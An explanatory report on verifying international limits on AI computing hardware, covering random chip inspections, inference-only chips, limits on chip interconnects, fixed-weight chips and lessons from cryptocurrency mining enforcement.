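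The mechanisms that would be most useful for a treaty are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started in late 2026, they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. Rapid growth in the world's AI computing capacity could shorten the second stage. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made in the next two years will provide about 91% of the total at the end of that period. But today's chips could still be used together to train large models.

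Ansari argues that these mechanisms can be useful even if they can be defeated. Tampering with thousands of chips one at a time would be slow and expensive even for a state, and inspectors could look for signs of it. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because it could affect every chip of the same type.

### Better chips need more checks

Inspectors can't examine every chip all the time, so they would have to choose some at random. Suppose a violation uses a fraction *f* of all the chips. One random check misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding it is therefore

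1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

When *f* is small, a 95% chance of success takes about 3 ÷ *f* checks. If new chips are *k* times as productive, the violator needs only 1/*k* as many, so inspectors need about *k* times as many checks. The table assumes that inspectors know of 100,000 chips and that a violation would need 1,000 ordinary ones:

| Productivity of the violator's chips | Chips needed | Share of all chips | Checks for a 95% chance |
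|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| Twice as productive | 500 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Ten times as productive | 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the total number of chips stays the same. If everyone switched to chips that were ten times as productive and bought only a tenth as many, *f* would still be 1% and the inspectors' work wouldn't increase. The same formula works if the violator uses the chips for only part of the period, but *f* is then the violator's share of all chip-hours.

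The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a violation. With a classifier that detects only 43% of disguised training, as in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, inspectors would need 696 checks of ordinary chips instead of 299. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, those checks would also produce about 20 false alarms to investigate.

Inspectors can save much of the extra work by checking powerful chips more often. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 chips are ten times as productive as the rest. A violator could use 100 of them, which is 1% of that group, or 1,000 of the other 90,000, which is 1.1%. Checking 299 of the more productive chips and 269 of the others would give a 95% chance of catching either violation. That makes 568 checks, compared with 2,995 if inspectors chose from all the chips equally.

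To decide how often to check each type of chip, inspectors need to know how productive it is at the work they are looking for. Nvidia's H20, for example, writes text for a single user much faster than its arithmetic speed suggests. If inspectors relied on arithmetic speed when looking for hidden text generation, they would check H20s only about an eighth as often as they should.

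## Would chips that do only one job be easier to verify?

Chips that could only run finished models would let inspectors ignore part of the world's hardware when enforcing a limit on training. Few current inference chips are restricted enough for that, and they can do a large share of the work of training when it uses reinforcement learning. Limiting the links between chips may be more practical because it works with existing hardware. Rules on how companies deploy models become harder to enforce as inference chips get cheaper.

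### Leaving some chips out

Scher and Thiergart propose a two-step check for compliance with a limit on large training runs. Inspectors first exclude hardware that couldn't contribute to such a run, then check that the remaining chips are doing something else. Scher and Thiergart think chipmakers could produce suitable inference-only chips in one to four years and recommend starting early.

In the earlier example, inspectors needed 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a violation that used 1,000 of 100,000 chips. If 60,000 of the chips can't train models, a violator has to use 1,000 of the other 40,000, and 119 random checks of those 40,000 give the same chance.

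Chips excluded from monitoring would have to be very bad at training. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on a violation, so they look for measures that would make a forbidden run at least 100 times slower. By that standard, a chip that trained at a tenth of a GPU's speed would still need monitoring.

### What training needs

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 2 for running a model, because training adds a backward pass that finds the corrections to the weights. The chips have to store intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass to reuse, along with a correction for each weight and, usually, running averages of past corrections. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the intermediate results. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 1,120 GB, compared with 70 GB to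 run it at 8 bits. Large training runs also need fast links between chips, because groups of chips have to combine their corrections.

Some of these requirements do little to prevent training on inference chips. The backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which inference chips already do well. The need for more precise numbers doesn't rule these chips out either, because some developers now train in 4 bits.

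| Chip | Main obstacle to training | Could it train a model? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 8-bit integer arithmetic | No | Google's description |
| Google's TPU 8i | Designed mainly for inference | Yes | Google's description |
| Amazon's Inferentia | Designed for inference | Probably, with little effort | Scher and Thiergart, citing a blog post |
| Groq 3 | Only about 500 MB of memory per chip | Perhaps, with about 2,200 chips for 70 billion parameters | Inference from its design |
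| Taalas HC1 | Permanent weights | Not the built-in weights | Inference from its design |

Scher and Thiergart suggest that some chips may be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Groq's chips follow a fixed schedule, but training repeats much the same calculation at every step, so a compiler could probably schedule training too. Groq's reliance on on-chip memory looks like the bigger obstacle, but even that may not rule out training, since Cerebras also relies on on-chip memory and sells its systems for both training and inference.

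Chipmakers could deliberately make future chips worse at training, but buyers would gain nothing from this, so a regulation or treaty would probably have to require it. If inspectors then stopped checking these chips, they would be relying on nobody finding a way around the restriction later. Keeping the chips on a register would let inspectors resume checks if someone did.

Another difficulty is that companies may install inference chips alongside GPUs. AMD wants to put Taalas chips in the same racks as its GPUs, according to CBINEWS, and Nvidia combines Groq chips with its own GPUs. Even if inspectors excluded the inference chips, they would still have to visit those sites to check the GPUs.

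### Limiting the links between chips

A verifier could instead restrict how chips communicate. Under a "fixed set" policy, each chip can exchange data quickly only with a small, specified group of others. A 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described how chips could enforce this themselves, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea for chips already in use. They would put the limit in the networking equipment, which inspectors and security cameras would monitor, and they think this could be ready in less than two years. O'Gara and colleagues add that knowing how many chips share fast links would help inspectors check a developer's claims about the size of a training run.

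Scher and Thiergart's example uses Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group sends about 810 GB of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. A group that only runs the model might receive 40,000 tokens per second, which takes 85 KB per second at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

A violator could reduce that gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that better methods could make the exchanges of corrections between groups 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Training would then need 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a limit of 125 KB per second, which would still make the run about 100 times slower.

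Splitting the model's layers between groups wouldn't get around the limit either, because the groups would have to send each other intermediate results for every token. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the link could carry the results for 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the violator compressed the data a hundredfold. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B over such a link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that allows fast transfers about every 48 hours. Services that generate images or video might need an exemption. Harack and colleagues warn that operators could easily reverse changes to network equipment, so inspectors would have to monitor it closely.

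The right speed limit and group size depend on the chip's design. In the earlier example of 128 H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model, the output alone came to 1.3 MB per second, ten times the suggested limit. One HC1 generates 17,000 tokens, or 36 KB, per second, so a link held to that limit could carry the output of only three HC1s. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 140 Groq chips, so a group of 128 would be too small.

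A limit on the number of chips also becomes looser as chips improve. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would take just over six years to do 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision, while 128 B200s could do it in about seven months at 4-bit precision. A treaty would therefore have to limit each group's total computing power as well as its number of chips.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning involves generating answers, scoring them and updating the weights, and only the last step needs chips that can train. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if developers came to spend most of their training compute on generating data, limits on links might not slow them down much.

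The share of FLOP that goes to generating answers depends on how many of them the developer trains on. If the model trains on *r* tokens for every token it processes while generating, then

generation's share = 2 ÷ (2 + 6*r*)

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) assumes that the model trains once on every answer, so *r* is 1 and generation takes 25% of the compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a forward pass through a reference model, so inference chips could do 40% of the compute.

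Developers often discard many answers, because a task provides no training signal if every attempt gets the same score. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation used 89% of the FLOP in a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. By the formula, the model trained on about one token for every 24 it processed while generating.

Generation can take a larger share of the chips' time than of the FLOP, because it uses the chips inefficiently and those that finish early often sit idle until the longest answers are done. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that generation took 49% of the time in a basic test and 58% with longer reasoning. Gholipour and colleagues also cite earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90%.

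To estimate how much of a whole training run could move to inference chips, suppose reinforcement learning takes 60% of it. That was Dean's guess for all post-training in 2026, so it may be too high. Multiplying 60% by each estimate gives:

| Estimate | Generation's share of reinforcement learning | Share of the whole run that could move |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP, training on every answer | 25% | 15% |
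| FLOP, with a reference model | 40% | 24% |
| FLOP, *Divergent Paths* | 89% | 53% |
| Time, Gholipour and colleagues' tests | 49–58% | 29–35% |
| Time, earlier measurements | 70–90% | 42–54% |

If 42% of the run moved to inference-only chips, the violator in the earlier example would need only 580 chips that can train. Inspectors choosing from 40,000 such chips would need 206 checks instead of 119, which is still fewer than the 299 they would need if they excluded no chips. But if only 30,000 of the 100,000 chips were inference-only, inspectors who excluded them would need about 360 checks, more than if they excluded none. In this simple model, excluding inference-only chips reduces the number of checks only if their share of all chips is larger than the share of the run that could move to them.

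If the developer moves this work to inference chips, it has to keep sending them new weights, because the model changes throughout training. Sending 70 GB of weights over Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB per second link would take six and a half days. The developer could use the fast transfers instead, but the chips would then work with weights up to two days old. Gholipour and colleagues explain that training on answers from an outdated model requires safeguards or corrections. They also warn that using different software to generate answers and to train can distort learning, because the two systems may calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Using two different kinds of chip would probably make this worse.

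These obstacles don't arise when the model generating the data stays the same. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas that help a larger, fixed model solve problems. Before each update to the small model, the large model writes 1,024 answers per problem and a judge scores each one. Almost all the computation goes into running models that the developer isn't training. Even a chip with permanent weights could do much of this work if it contained the right model.

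Ansari concludes that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

### A model that cannot change

The Taalas HC1 is the extreme case of a single-purpose chip. Most governance proposals assume that chips load their models as software, which the HC1 does not do, so its possible advantages for verification have to be inferred from its design.

A developer could register a hash of the weights and let a regulator test the model before the factory makes any chips. Once inspectors had approved the basic design, they could focus on the two chip layers that change from one model to the next. They could then send test prompts to a finished chip and compare its answers with those of a software copy that imitates its unusual 3-bit and 6-bit arithmetic. They could also scan the circuits of a few chips and compare them with the approved design, but Baker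 and colleagues list this kind of comparison as an open research problem.

Harack and colleagues describe a related but speculative idea for devices such as AI-enabled weapons, whose owners could replace an approved model after an inspection. The device would encrypt the model with a secret key generated by a tamper-sensitive enclosure, then blow a set of fuses so that nobody could install another model. The HC1 already can't switch models, though its owner could still run a copy of the same model on other hardware.

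Harack and colleagues consider the loss of updates a major technical and political drawback of their scheme, and the HC1 has the same problem. If researchers find that a model helps people make weapons, a company that hosts it can replace it on its servers. Replacing the model in an HC1 means making a new chip, which takes two months by Taalas's account. The company could turn off chips in its own data centres, but other owners might refuse to turn off theirs. Adding Petrie's licensing circuits, which stop a chip when its allowance runs out, would give a regulator some control over chips after they are sold.

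The HC1's behaviour isn't completely fixed either. Bajic says that it supports low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing the original ones. For an input *x*, a layer with an adapter calculates

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

*W* is the permanent grid of weights, and *A* and *B* are much smaller grids that the owner can replace. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has a typical rank of 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*.

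Scher and Thiergart note that developers could use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, and adapters are a common way to fine-tune. Registering the built-in model would therefore not be enough. Inspectors would also need attestation, or something similar, to know which adapter the chip was using. A chipmaker could avoid this by building in the adapter or making the chip accept only adapters that a regulator had signed, but customers would lose some flexibility.

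### Rules on deployment

A limit on large training runs mainly concerns the chips that can take part in one, but a rule on deployment applies wherever a model runs, so verification must also cover inference chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers may widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their proposed guarantee processors could issue receipts for inference, showing that a company was running an approved model with its safeguards on. To prove that its chips did nothing else, the company would need receipts that accounted for all their capacity.

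Cheap, fast chips would make verification a much larger job. A thousand HC1s could generate 17 million tokens per second using about 200 kilowatts. Rechecking declared answers would be manageable, because a checker can process a finished answer all at once instead of generating it token by token. In theory, one H100 could recheck the output of about seven HC1s. Finding undeclared chips would be much harder. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, but a company could serve many users with far fewer HC1s.

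Controlling specialized chips would achieve little for small models, which can run on other hardware. heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out that a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer. Large models are easier to control. A trillion-parameter model would need about 50 of Taalas's planned HC2 chips, each with its own design, so a regulator could check them at the factory.

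However, Scher and Thiergart also propose keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre. Selling such chips would conflict with this proposal because every set sold would contain a complete copy of the model.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest running a classifier alongside the model to flag prohibited requests, which they expect would add less than 10% to the cost of inference. The classifier could miss most prohibited requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many of them. If it caught only 1% of prohibited requests, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one in 299. With a chip as fast and cheap as the HC1, the classifier might also need specialized hardware to keep up.

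## What does cryptocurrency mining show about watching and restricting hardware?

Mining hardware has been fairly easy for outsiders to detect but hard for governments and chipmakers to restrict. Analysts have estimated which machines are on Bitcoin's network by comparing public data with data from real machines. Yet miners in China probably still use gigawatts of power five years after the government banned mining, and Nvidia's attempt to keep miners away from its gaming GPUs failed in little more than a year. AI inspectors couldn't count on detecting hardware as easily, because AI developers, unlike miners, don't have to publish their results.

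Some opponents of regulation expected specialized hardware to be easy to control. In *PoW change and key reuse*, dEBRYUNE and dnaleor (2018) set out the policy of Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. They argued that only a few companies could make competitive mining ASICs, so a government could force those companies to add a "kill-switch" or could allow only licensed buyers. They wanted to keep ASICs off Monero's network partly because of this risk, since they thought licensing general-purpose computers would probably be infeasible.

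### What public blocks reveal

To earn a reward, a Bitcoin miner has to publish a block, which proves that somebody did the work. Anyone can therefore calculate the speed of the whole network:

hashes per second = average tries per block ÷ seconds between blocks

In July 2017, mining a block took about 2⁷¹ hashes and ten minutes, so the network was computing about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second, or 3.9 exahashes per second (EH/s). That total includes machines their owners had not disclosed.

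Blocks also contain clues about the type of machine that mined them. Helmy, Nuzzi and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Network*, a newsletter from the data company Coin Metrics, used the nonce in each block to estimate which machines miners were using. Bitcoin's nonce is a number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. The winning nonces are spread unevenly over that range, even though each nonce is equally likely to succeed, because the design of most ASICs leaves a recognizable pattern. The team collected data from real machines and looked for the same patterns in the blocks.

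The pattern of winning nonces can reveal a mining machine model's share of the network. In a simplified case, suppose 40% of one model's winning nonces fall in a certain band, compared with 20% for all other machines. If 25% of recent blocks have nonces in that band, machines of that model must be doing a quarter of the work, because 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%.

Helmy and colleagues used each model's share and rated efficiency to estimate that Bitcoin mining used 13.4 gigawatts in May 2023, about 16% less than the Cambridge estimate of 15.9 gigawatts. According to extracts in No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining*, the method's main limit is that it becomes unreliable for models that do little of the mining. Miners find about 4,300 blocks a month, so a model with 1% of the network finds about 43, but one with 0.1% finds only about four,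 which is too few to show a pattern.

Nonces may reveal a chip before its maker announces it. An earlier issue, Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* (2019), examined one binary digit of Ethereum's nonces, which should be 1 about half the time. Starting in mid-March 2018, the share of 1s kept falling. Bitmain announced its first Ethereum ASIC in April and promised to deliver it in July. Somebody may already have been running such machines in March, although new mining software could have caused the same change.

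The nearest equivalent for AI is the rounding error in a model's results, which can identify the chip and software that produced them. But inspectors can examine only the results that a developer gives them, whereas Bitcoin's blocks are public.

### How Monero exposed hidden ASICs

Monero's programmers could change the calculation miners had to perform. A change made existing ASICs useless, while miners with CPUs or GPUs only had to update their software. In February 2018, dEBRYUNE and dnaleor announced plans for small changes twice a year, partly to protect against undetected ASICs.

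Monero's network speed fell from 1,030 to 158 million hashes per second after the change in April 2018, according to CryptoSlate's *Analysis Suggests that 85 Percent of Monero Network is Dominated by ASICs*. If ASICs accounted for the whole drop, they had been doing 85% of the mining. However, CryptoGlobe's *Monero's Hashrate Drops Over 80% After ASIC-Resisting Hard Fork* (2018) mentions another possible explanation, that some ordinary miners hadn't yet updated their software.

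The speed recovered to about 480 million within three days. CryptoSlate attributes this to GPU miners returning because mining was profitable again. Even if the recovery came entirely from late updates instead, and every ordinary miner had updated by then, ASICs had still been doing most of the mining (53%).

Chipmakers soon returned with new designs. In early 2019, a pseudonymous analyst called MoneroCrusher estimated that about 5,400 ASICs were doing 85.2% of the mining. Their makers had apparently tried to hide them by having them pick nonces at random. But ordinary miners' nonces weren't completely random, so the new machines stood out.

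Monero's next change, in March 2019, tested this estimate. CryptoGlobe's *Monero's Hashrate Plummets Over 80% After Hard Fork Curbs ASIC Mining* (2019) reported that the network's speed fell by 83%, but warned that the early data was uncertain. The newsletter Formal Verification gives smaller drops of 74% in 2018 and 70% in 2019. Even the lower figures suggest that ASICs had again taken over most of the mining within a year.

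A miner loses almost no efficiency by disguising its work, because any nonce is as good as another. The loss is larger in AI, where disguising training made it 28% to 69% slower in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

Monero later tried to favour CPUs by adopting RandomX, an algorithm that runs random programs and needs a lot of memory. This hasn't kept specialized machines away permanently. ASIC Miner Value's *Antminer X9 (1Mh/s)* lists a Bitmain machine for RandomX with a release date of August 2026.

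AI regulators cannot change the calculation in this way, and GPUs could run almost any replacement. The closest substitute is an expiring licence, as in Petrie's proposal for off-switches. A chip hidden from the regulator would stop working once its licence expired.

### China's ban and the missing miners

China did more cryptocurrency mining than any other country until its government banned mining in 2021. The table's earlier estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The later ones are by Hashrate Index, taken from Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The speed for January 2022 is calculated from Cambridge's other figures.

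| Period | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Speed (EH/s) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

The zero for China is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge infers locations from the internet addresses of miners who connect to certain mining pools, which combine many miners' computing power and share the rewards. A miner in China who connects through a relay server in another country appears to be in that country. Cambridge thinks it likely that many Chinese miners did this when the ban began, then grew confident enough to use relays inside China. Its map also showed 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

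Cambridge's totals support this explanation. Reported mining in China rose by 30 EH/s between August and September 2021, but the figures imply that the whole network grew by only about 16 EH/s, so reported mining elsewhere must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Miners in China probably stopped appearing to be abroad, since few miners outside China had a reason to shut down.

Another weakness is that the sample covered only part of the network. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the participating pools represented 32% to 38% of the network, and most had once been based in China. In September 2021, they had 38% of the network and placed 22.3% of their mining in China, so the mining directly observed there was only 8.5% of the world total. The rest of the estimate assumes that miners in other pools had the same geographical spread. Cambridge's figures are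 therefore good evidence that a lot of mining continued in China, but they don't reliably show its exact share or how it changed from month to month.

Cambridge argues that hidden locations usually cause only moderate errors, because miners who connect through a distant relay lose rewards when their blocks arrive late. It makes an exception for sudden shocks such as a ban. That exception matters for AI because inspectors would most need location data just after a new restriction, when owners would have the strongest reason to falsify it. Timing a chip's signed replies would be more robust, because a relay can't make a distant chip appear close.

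Later estimates of China's share also draw on other evidence. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes an estimate based on pool data, trade in machines and use of firmware. Sales figures also suggest that China's share is sizable. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Reuters also quotes the data firm CryptoQuant's estimate that 15% to 20% of the world's mining capacity was in China, somewhat above Hashrate Index's figure.

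The ban drove many miners abroad but reduced the world's mining only briefly. The network's speed fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021 and had almost returned to its earlier level by the end of December. The 115 EH/s of mining that remains in China would need about 3.2 gigawatts at the average efficiency in Cambridge's 2024 survey. Even if every machine needed only 15 J/TH, they would need 1.7 gigawatts in total, close to the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025.

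China may have tolerated some of this mining rather than failed to find it. A source at a machine maker told Reuters that mining had recovered partly because of surplus electricity and computing power, after cash-strapped local governments built too many data centres. Making and selling mining machines remains legal in China, according to Canaan, so the ban never tested the argument that governments can control specialized hardware through its few manufacturers. US restrictions on AI chips rely much more on controlling sales.

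A ban can also exempt the government that imposes it. Venezuela reaffirmed its total ban in May 2026, yet Philpot's estimate of mining there rose from 5 to 6 EH/s over the quarter. Philpot cites a specialist who says the state runs most of the mining and enforces the ban against private miners. By contrast, Iran's mining fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after US and Israeli strikes in February 2026 disrupted its electricity supply. Philpot expects any recovery to depend on repairs to the grid.

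### Nvidia's limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming GPU that slowed down when it detected Ethereum mining. Notebookcheck gives its mining speed as 25 million hashes per second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million without it. Nvidia told journalists that the limiter was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The driver, the software that lets a computer use the GPU, had to complete a secure exchange with the chip and the card's firmware.

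Less than a month later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the full limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* describes how miners who installed it could run some of the cards at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies remained available online. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports that cards shipped from mid-May would require a newer driver than the faulty one, but this did not affect cards Nvidia had already sold.

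The revised limiter lasted about a year. Mining software gradually recovered part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later.

Even when it worked, the limiter only halved a card's mining speed, so two limited cards could mine as fast as one unrestricted card. Scher and Thiergart want a hundredfold slowdown for forbidden AI training. The accidental driver release also exposes a gap in the argument that defeating controls on thousands of AI chips would be slow and expensive. Anyone can copy a faulty driver to 10,000 chips almost as easily as to one, though the argument may hold for physical tampering.

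Data centres offer some protection that gaming computers lack. Nobody checked what miners installed on their own computers, but inspectors at a data centre could use attestation to check which software each chip had started with, and could require owners to remove a faulty version.

### Remote shutdown and suspicion between states

In April 2017, critics of Bitmain publicized "Antbleed", their name for a function in Bitmain's firmware that could shut down mining machines remotely. CoinDesk's *Antbleed* cited estimates that Bitmain made as many as 70% of all mining chips, but found no clear data on how many machines ran the affected software.

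Bitmain first described the remote shutdown function as a way for owners to control their own machines, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer and Everyone Else's*. In a fuller statement, *Antminer Firmware Update* (2017), Bitmain called it an unfinished anti-theft feature. The company gave examples of hosting companies that had kept customers' machines, including about 1,000 machines in the Chinese city of Shenyang, and denied ever intending to use the feature without the owner's permission.

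People outside Bitmain could also have misused the function, because it didn't check who had sent a shutdown command. Brave New Coin's *Antbleed Exposes 70 Percent of Bitcoin Miners to Attack* quotes a warning that anyone who intercepted the connection or took over the web address could have shut down machines worldwide. Bitmain and outside programmers released fixes, but owners had to install them by hand.

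Suspicion of the company continued, and in November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had investigated whether Bitmain's machines could be used to spy or to sabotage the power grid. Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used for* describes how officials intercepted imported machines, took them apart and tested their chips and code. The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025) reports that Bitmain called the allegations "unequivocally false" and denied that it could control the machines remotely. The investigation shows how seriously a government can take the possibility of a hidden control, though it isn't evidence that one exists.

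A shutdown feature in AI chips would invite the same suspicion, especially if the manufacturer's government held the key. Petrie's design avoids Antbleed's simplest flaw by requiring a signature on every licence, but foreign buyers would still depend on whoever signs. Requiring signatures from two governments would prevent either from extending a chip's allowance alone, but either could still shut the chip down by refusing to sign.

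### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bitcoin miners have to publish the blocks they mine to earn anything, but an AI developer can train a model and use it internally without publishing anything. Inspectors therefore have no public total to compare with the chips that developers declare. Factory and sales records could provide a total for chips, but they wouldn't show how much work those chips have done.

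Mining is also much easier to spread across many sites than large training runs, which need thousands of chips with fast links between them. Miners can test each nonce independently, so 1,000 machines at 1,000 sites can mine about as well as 1,000 in one building. Cambridge reports that China's underground miners relied on small, dispersed sites and off-grid electricity.

Training clusters should therefore be easier to find than mines, but they don't necessarily use much power compared with illegal mining. At 700 watts each, the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would draw about 11 megawatts, less than 1% of the power that miners in China probably use. Better methods for training over slow links would also make it easier to split a run between sites.

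Inference resembles mining more closely than training does. Different users' requests are largely independent, so a company can serve them from many small sites, as long as each has enough chips to hold the model. China's experience with mining is therefore a better guide to enforcing rules on deployment than to enforcing a limit on large training runs.

Cryptocurrency mining and AI are starting to share sites. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, often using land and electricity they already have. A large grid connection at a registered mine is therefore weak evidence that the site only mines Bitcoin. Its pattern of electricity use could provide a clue. Ethan Vera of Luxor, the company behind Hashrate Index, says that mines can power down instantly when electricity is scarce, which AI sites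 can't yet do. If a mine stopped powering down during shortages, inspectors would have a reason to visit, although its owner might just have signed a different electricity contract.

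## Does verification get harder when more companies design AI chips?

More chip designers mean more work for inspectors, because each design needs its own security features and reference data. A bigger difficulty is that companies such as Google design, own and run their own chips, so they would be vouching for themselves. Most designers still depend on the same few factories and memory makers, whose records could expose a false chip count. Chinese chips are the main exception, and a US law would have little power over them.

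### Who supplies AI compute

In early 2022, Nvidia chips provided nearly all of the computing power in Epoch AI's count of AI chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's share of the cumulative total had fallen to about 65%. Google's TPUs made up about 18%, leaving roughly 17% for AMD, Amazon and Huawei together. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's capacity, and TPUs provide almost 4 million of that. The other large US cloud companies have bought most of their capacity from Nvidia.

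Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as their leading source, at least by rated speed, which may differ from the speed users get. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China under licence, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, which would add about a tenth to the Chinese figure if all of them were H100s.

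Epoch AI also leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips, because they make far fewer than Google and Amazon. OpenAI may become a larger supplier. In October 2025, it announced a plan with the chip company Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators of its own design, starting in the second half of 2026. That is more than five times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025.

### When the owner is also the designer

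Attestation normally involves a chipmaker and a separate owner. Nvidia puts a secret key in each GPU and a cloud company buys the GPU, so an inspector who distrusts the cloud company can ask Nvidia which keys are genuine. Google both makes and owns the TPUs in its data centres. It could leave some chips off the list of keys, or give a genuine key to a computer that only imitates a TPU. The signatures would all be valid, but the inspector would be relying on the company under inspection to say which keys belong to real chips and whether the list is complete.

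A chip that is never sold also leaves fewer records. When Nvidia sells GPUs to Microsoft, an inspector can compare the two companies' accounts. Google can use its TPUs without selling them, so outsiders' estimates of its capacity are rough. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's TPU capacity runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That gap of 1.4 million is larger than all the capacity Epoch counts in China.

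Rare designs would take up a disproportionate share of inspectors' time. Meta has far fewer of its own chips than Google does, but they may need about as many power measurements and software checks. For rare designs, inspectors might do better to rely on seals, cameras and limits on network speed, which require less knowledge of the design.

Having several designs does limit the damage from a single security flaw. Suppose every design has a 10% chance of a flaw that lets owners defeat its safeguards. If all chips share one design, there is a 10% chance of losing control of all of them. With five independent designs, each used for a fifth of the chips, the chance that at least one has a flaw is

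1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

On average, a tenth of the chips are exposed in both cases. But a violator who needs only 1% of the world's chips can choose whichever design has the flaw, so the five designs make that violator about four times as likely to find exposed chips.

### What the designers share

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all HBM. Their records could help inspectors check what a company like Google declares about its own chips.

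A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. Suppose TSMC reports that it processed 10,000 wafers for a customer, and inspectors know only that between 60% and 80% of the chips worked. The customer could then have from 360,000 to 480,000 working chips. Memory deliveries can narrow that range. If each chip needs eight stacks of HBM and the memory makers delivered 3.2 million stacks, the customer can have finished at most 400,000 chips. A company that declared 300,000 would have to account for at least 60,000 more.

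This second check doesn't work for chips without HBM, such as those from Groq, Cerebras and Taalas. Neither check works for Huawei's newer chips, which mostly come from Chinese factories, unless China agrees to share the records.

Chip designers have also begun to share security features. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 as an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity, checks its firmware at start-up and signs attestations. OpenTitan, which Google launched with several partners in 2019, is an open design for a security chip with similar functions. Outside experts can study these designs once and apply what they learn to every chip that uses them. But a flaw in a shared component could affect many companies' chips at once, which removes some of the protection of having several designs.

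A public design doesn't solve the problem of self-vouching either. Inspectors would still need evidence that the factory had built the published circuit, and the chip's designer would usually still issue the keys. An inspector or the factory could supervise this or keep a separate list of the keys. Caliptra and OpenTitan also deal mainly with identity and start-up software, so they wouldn't show how much computation a chip had done.

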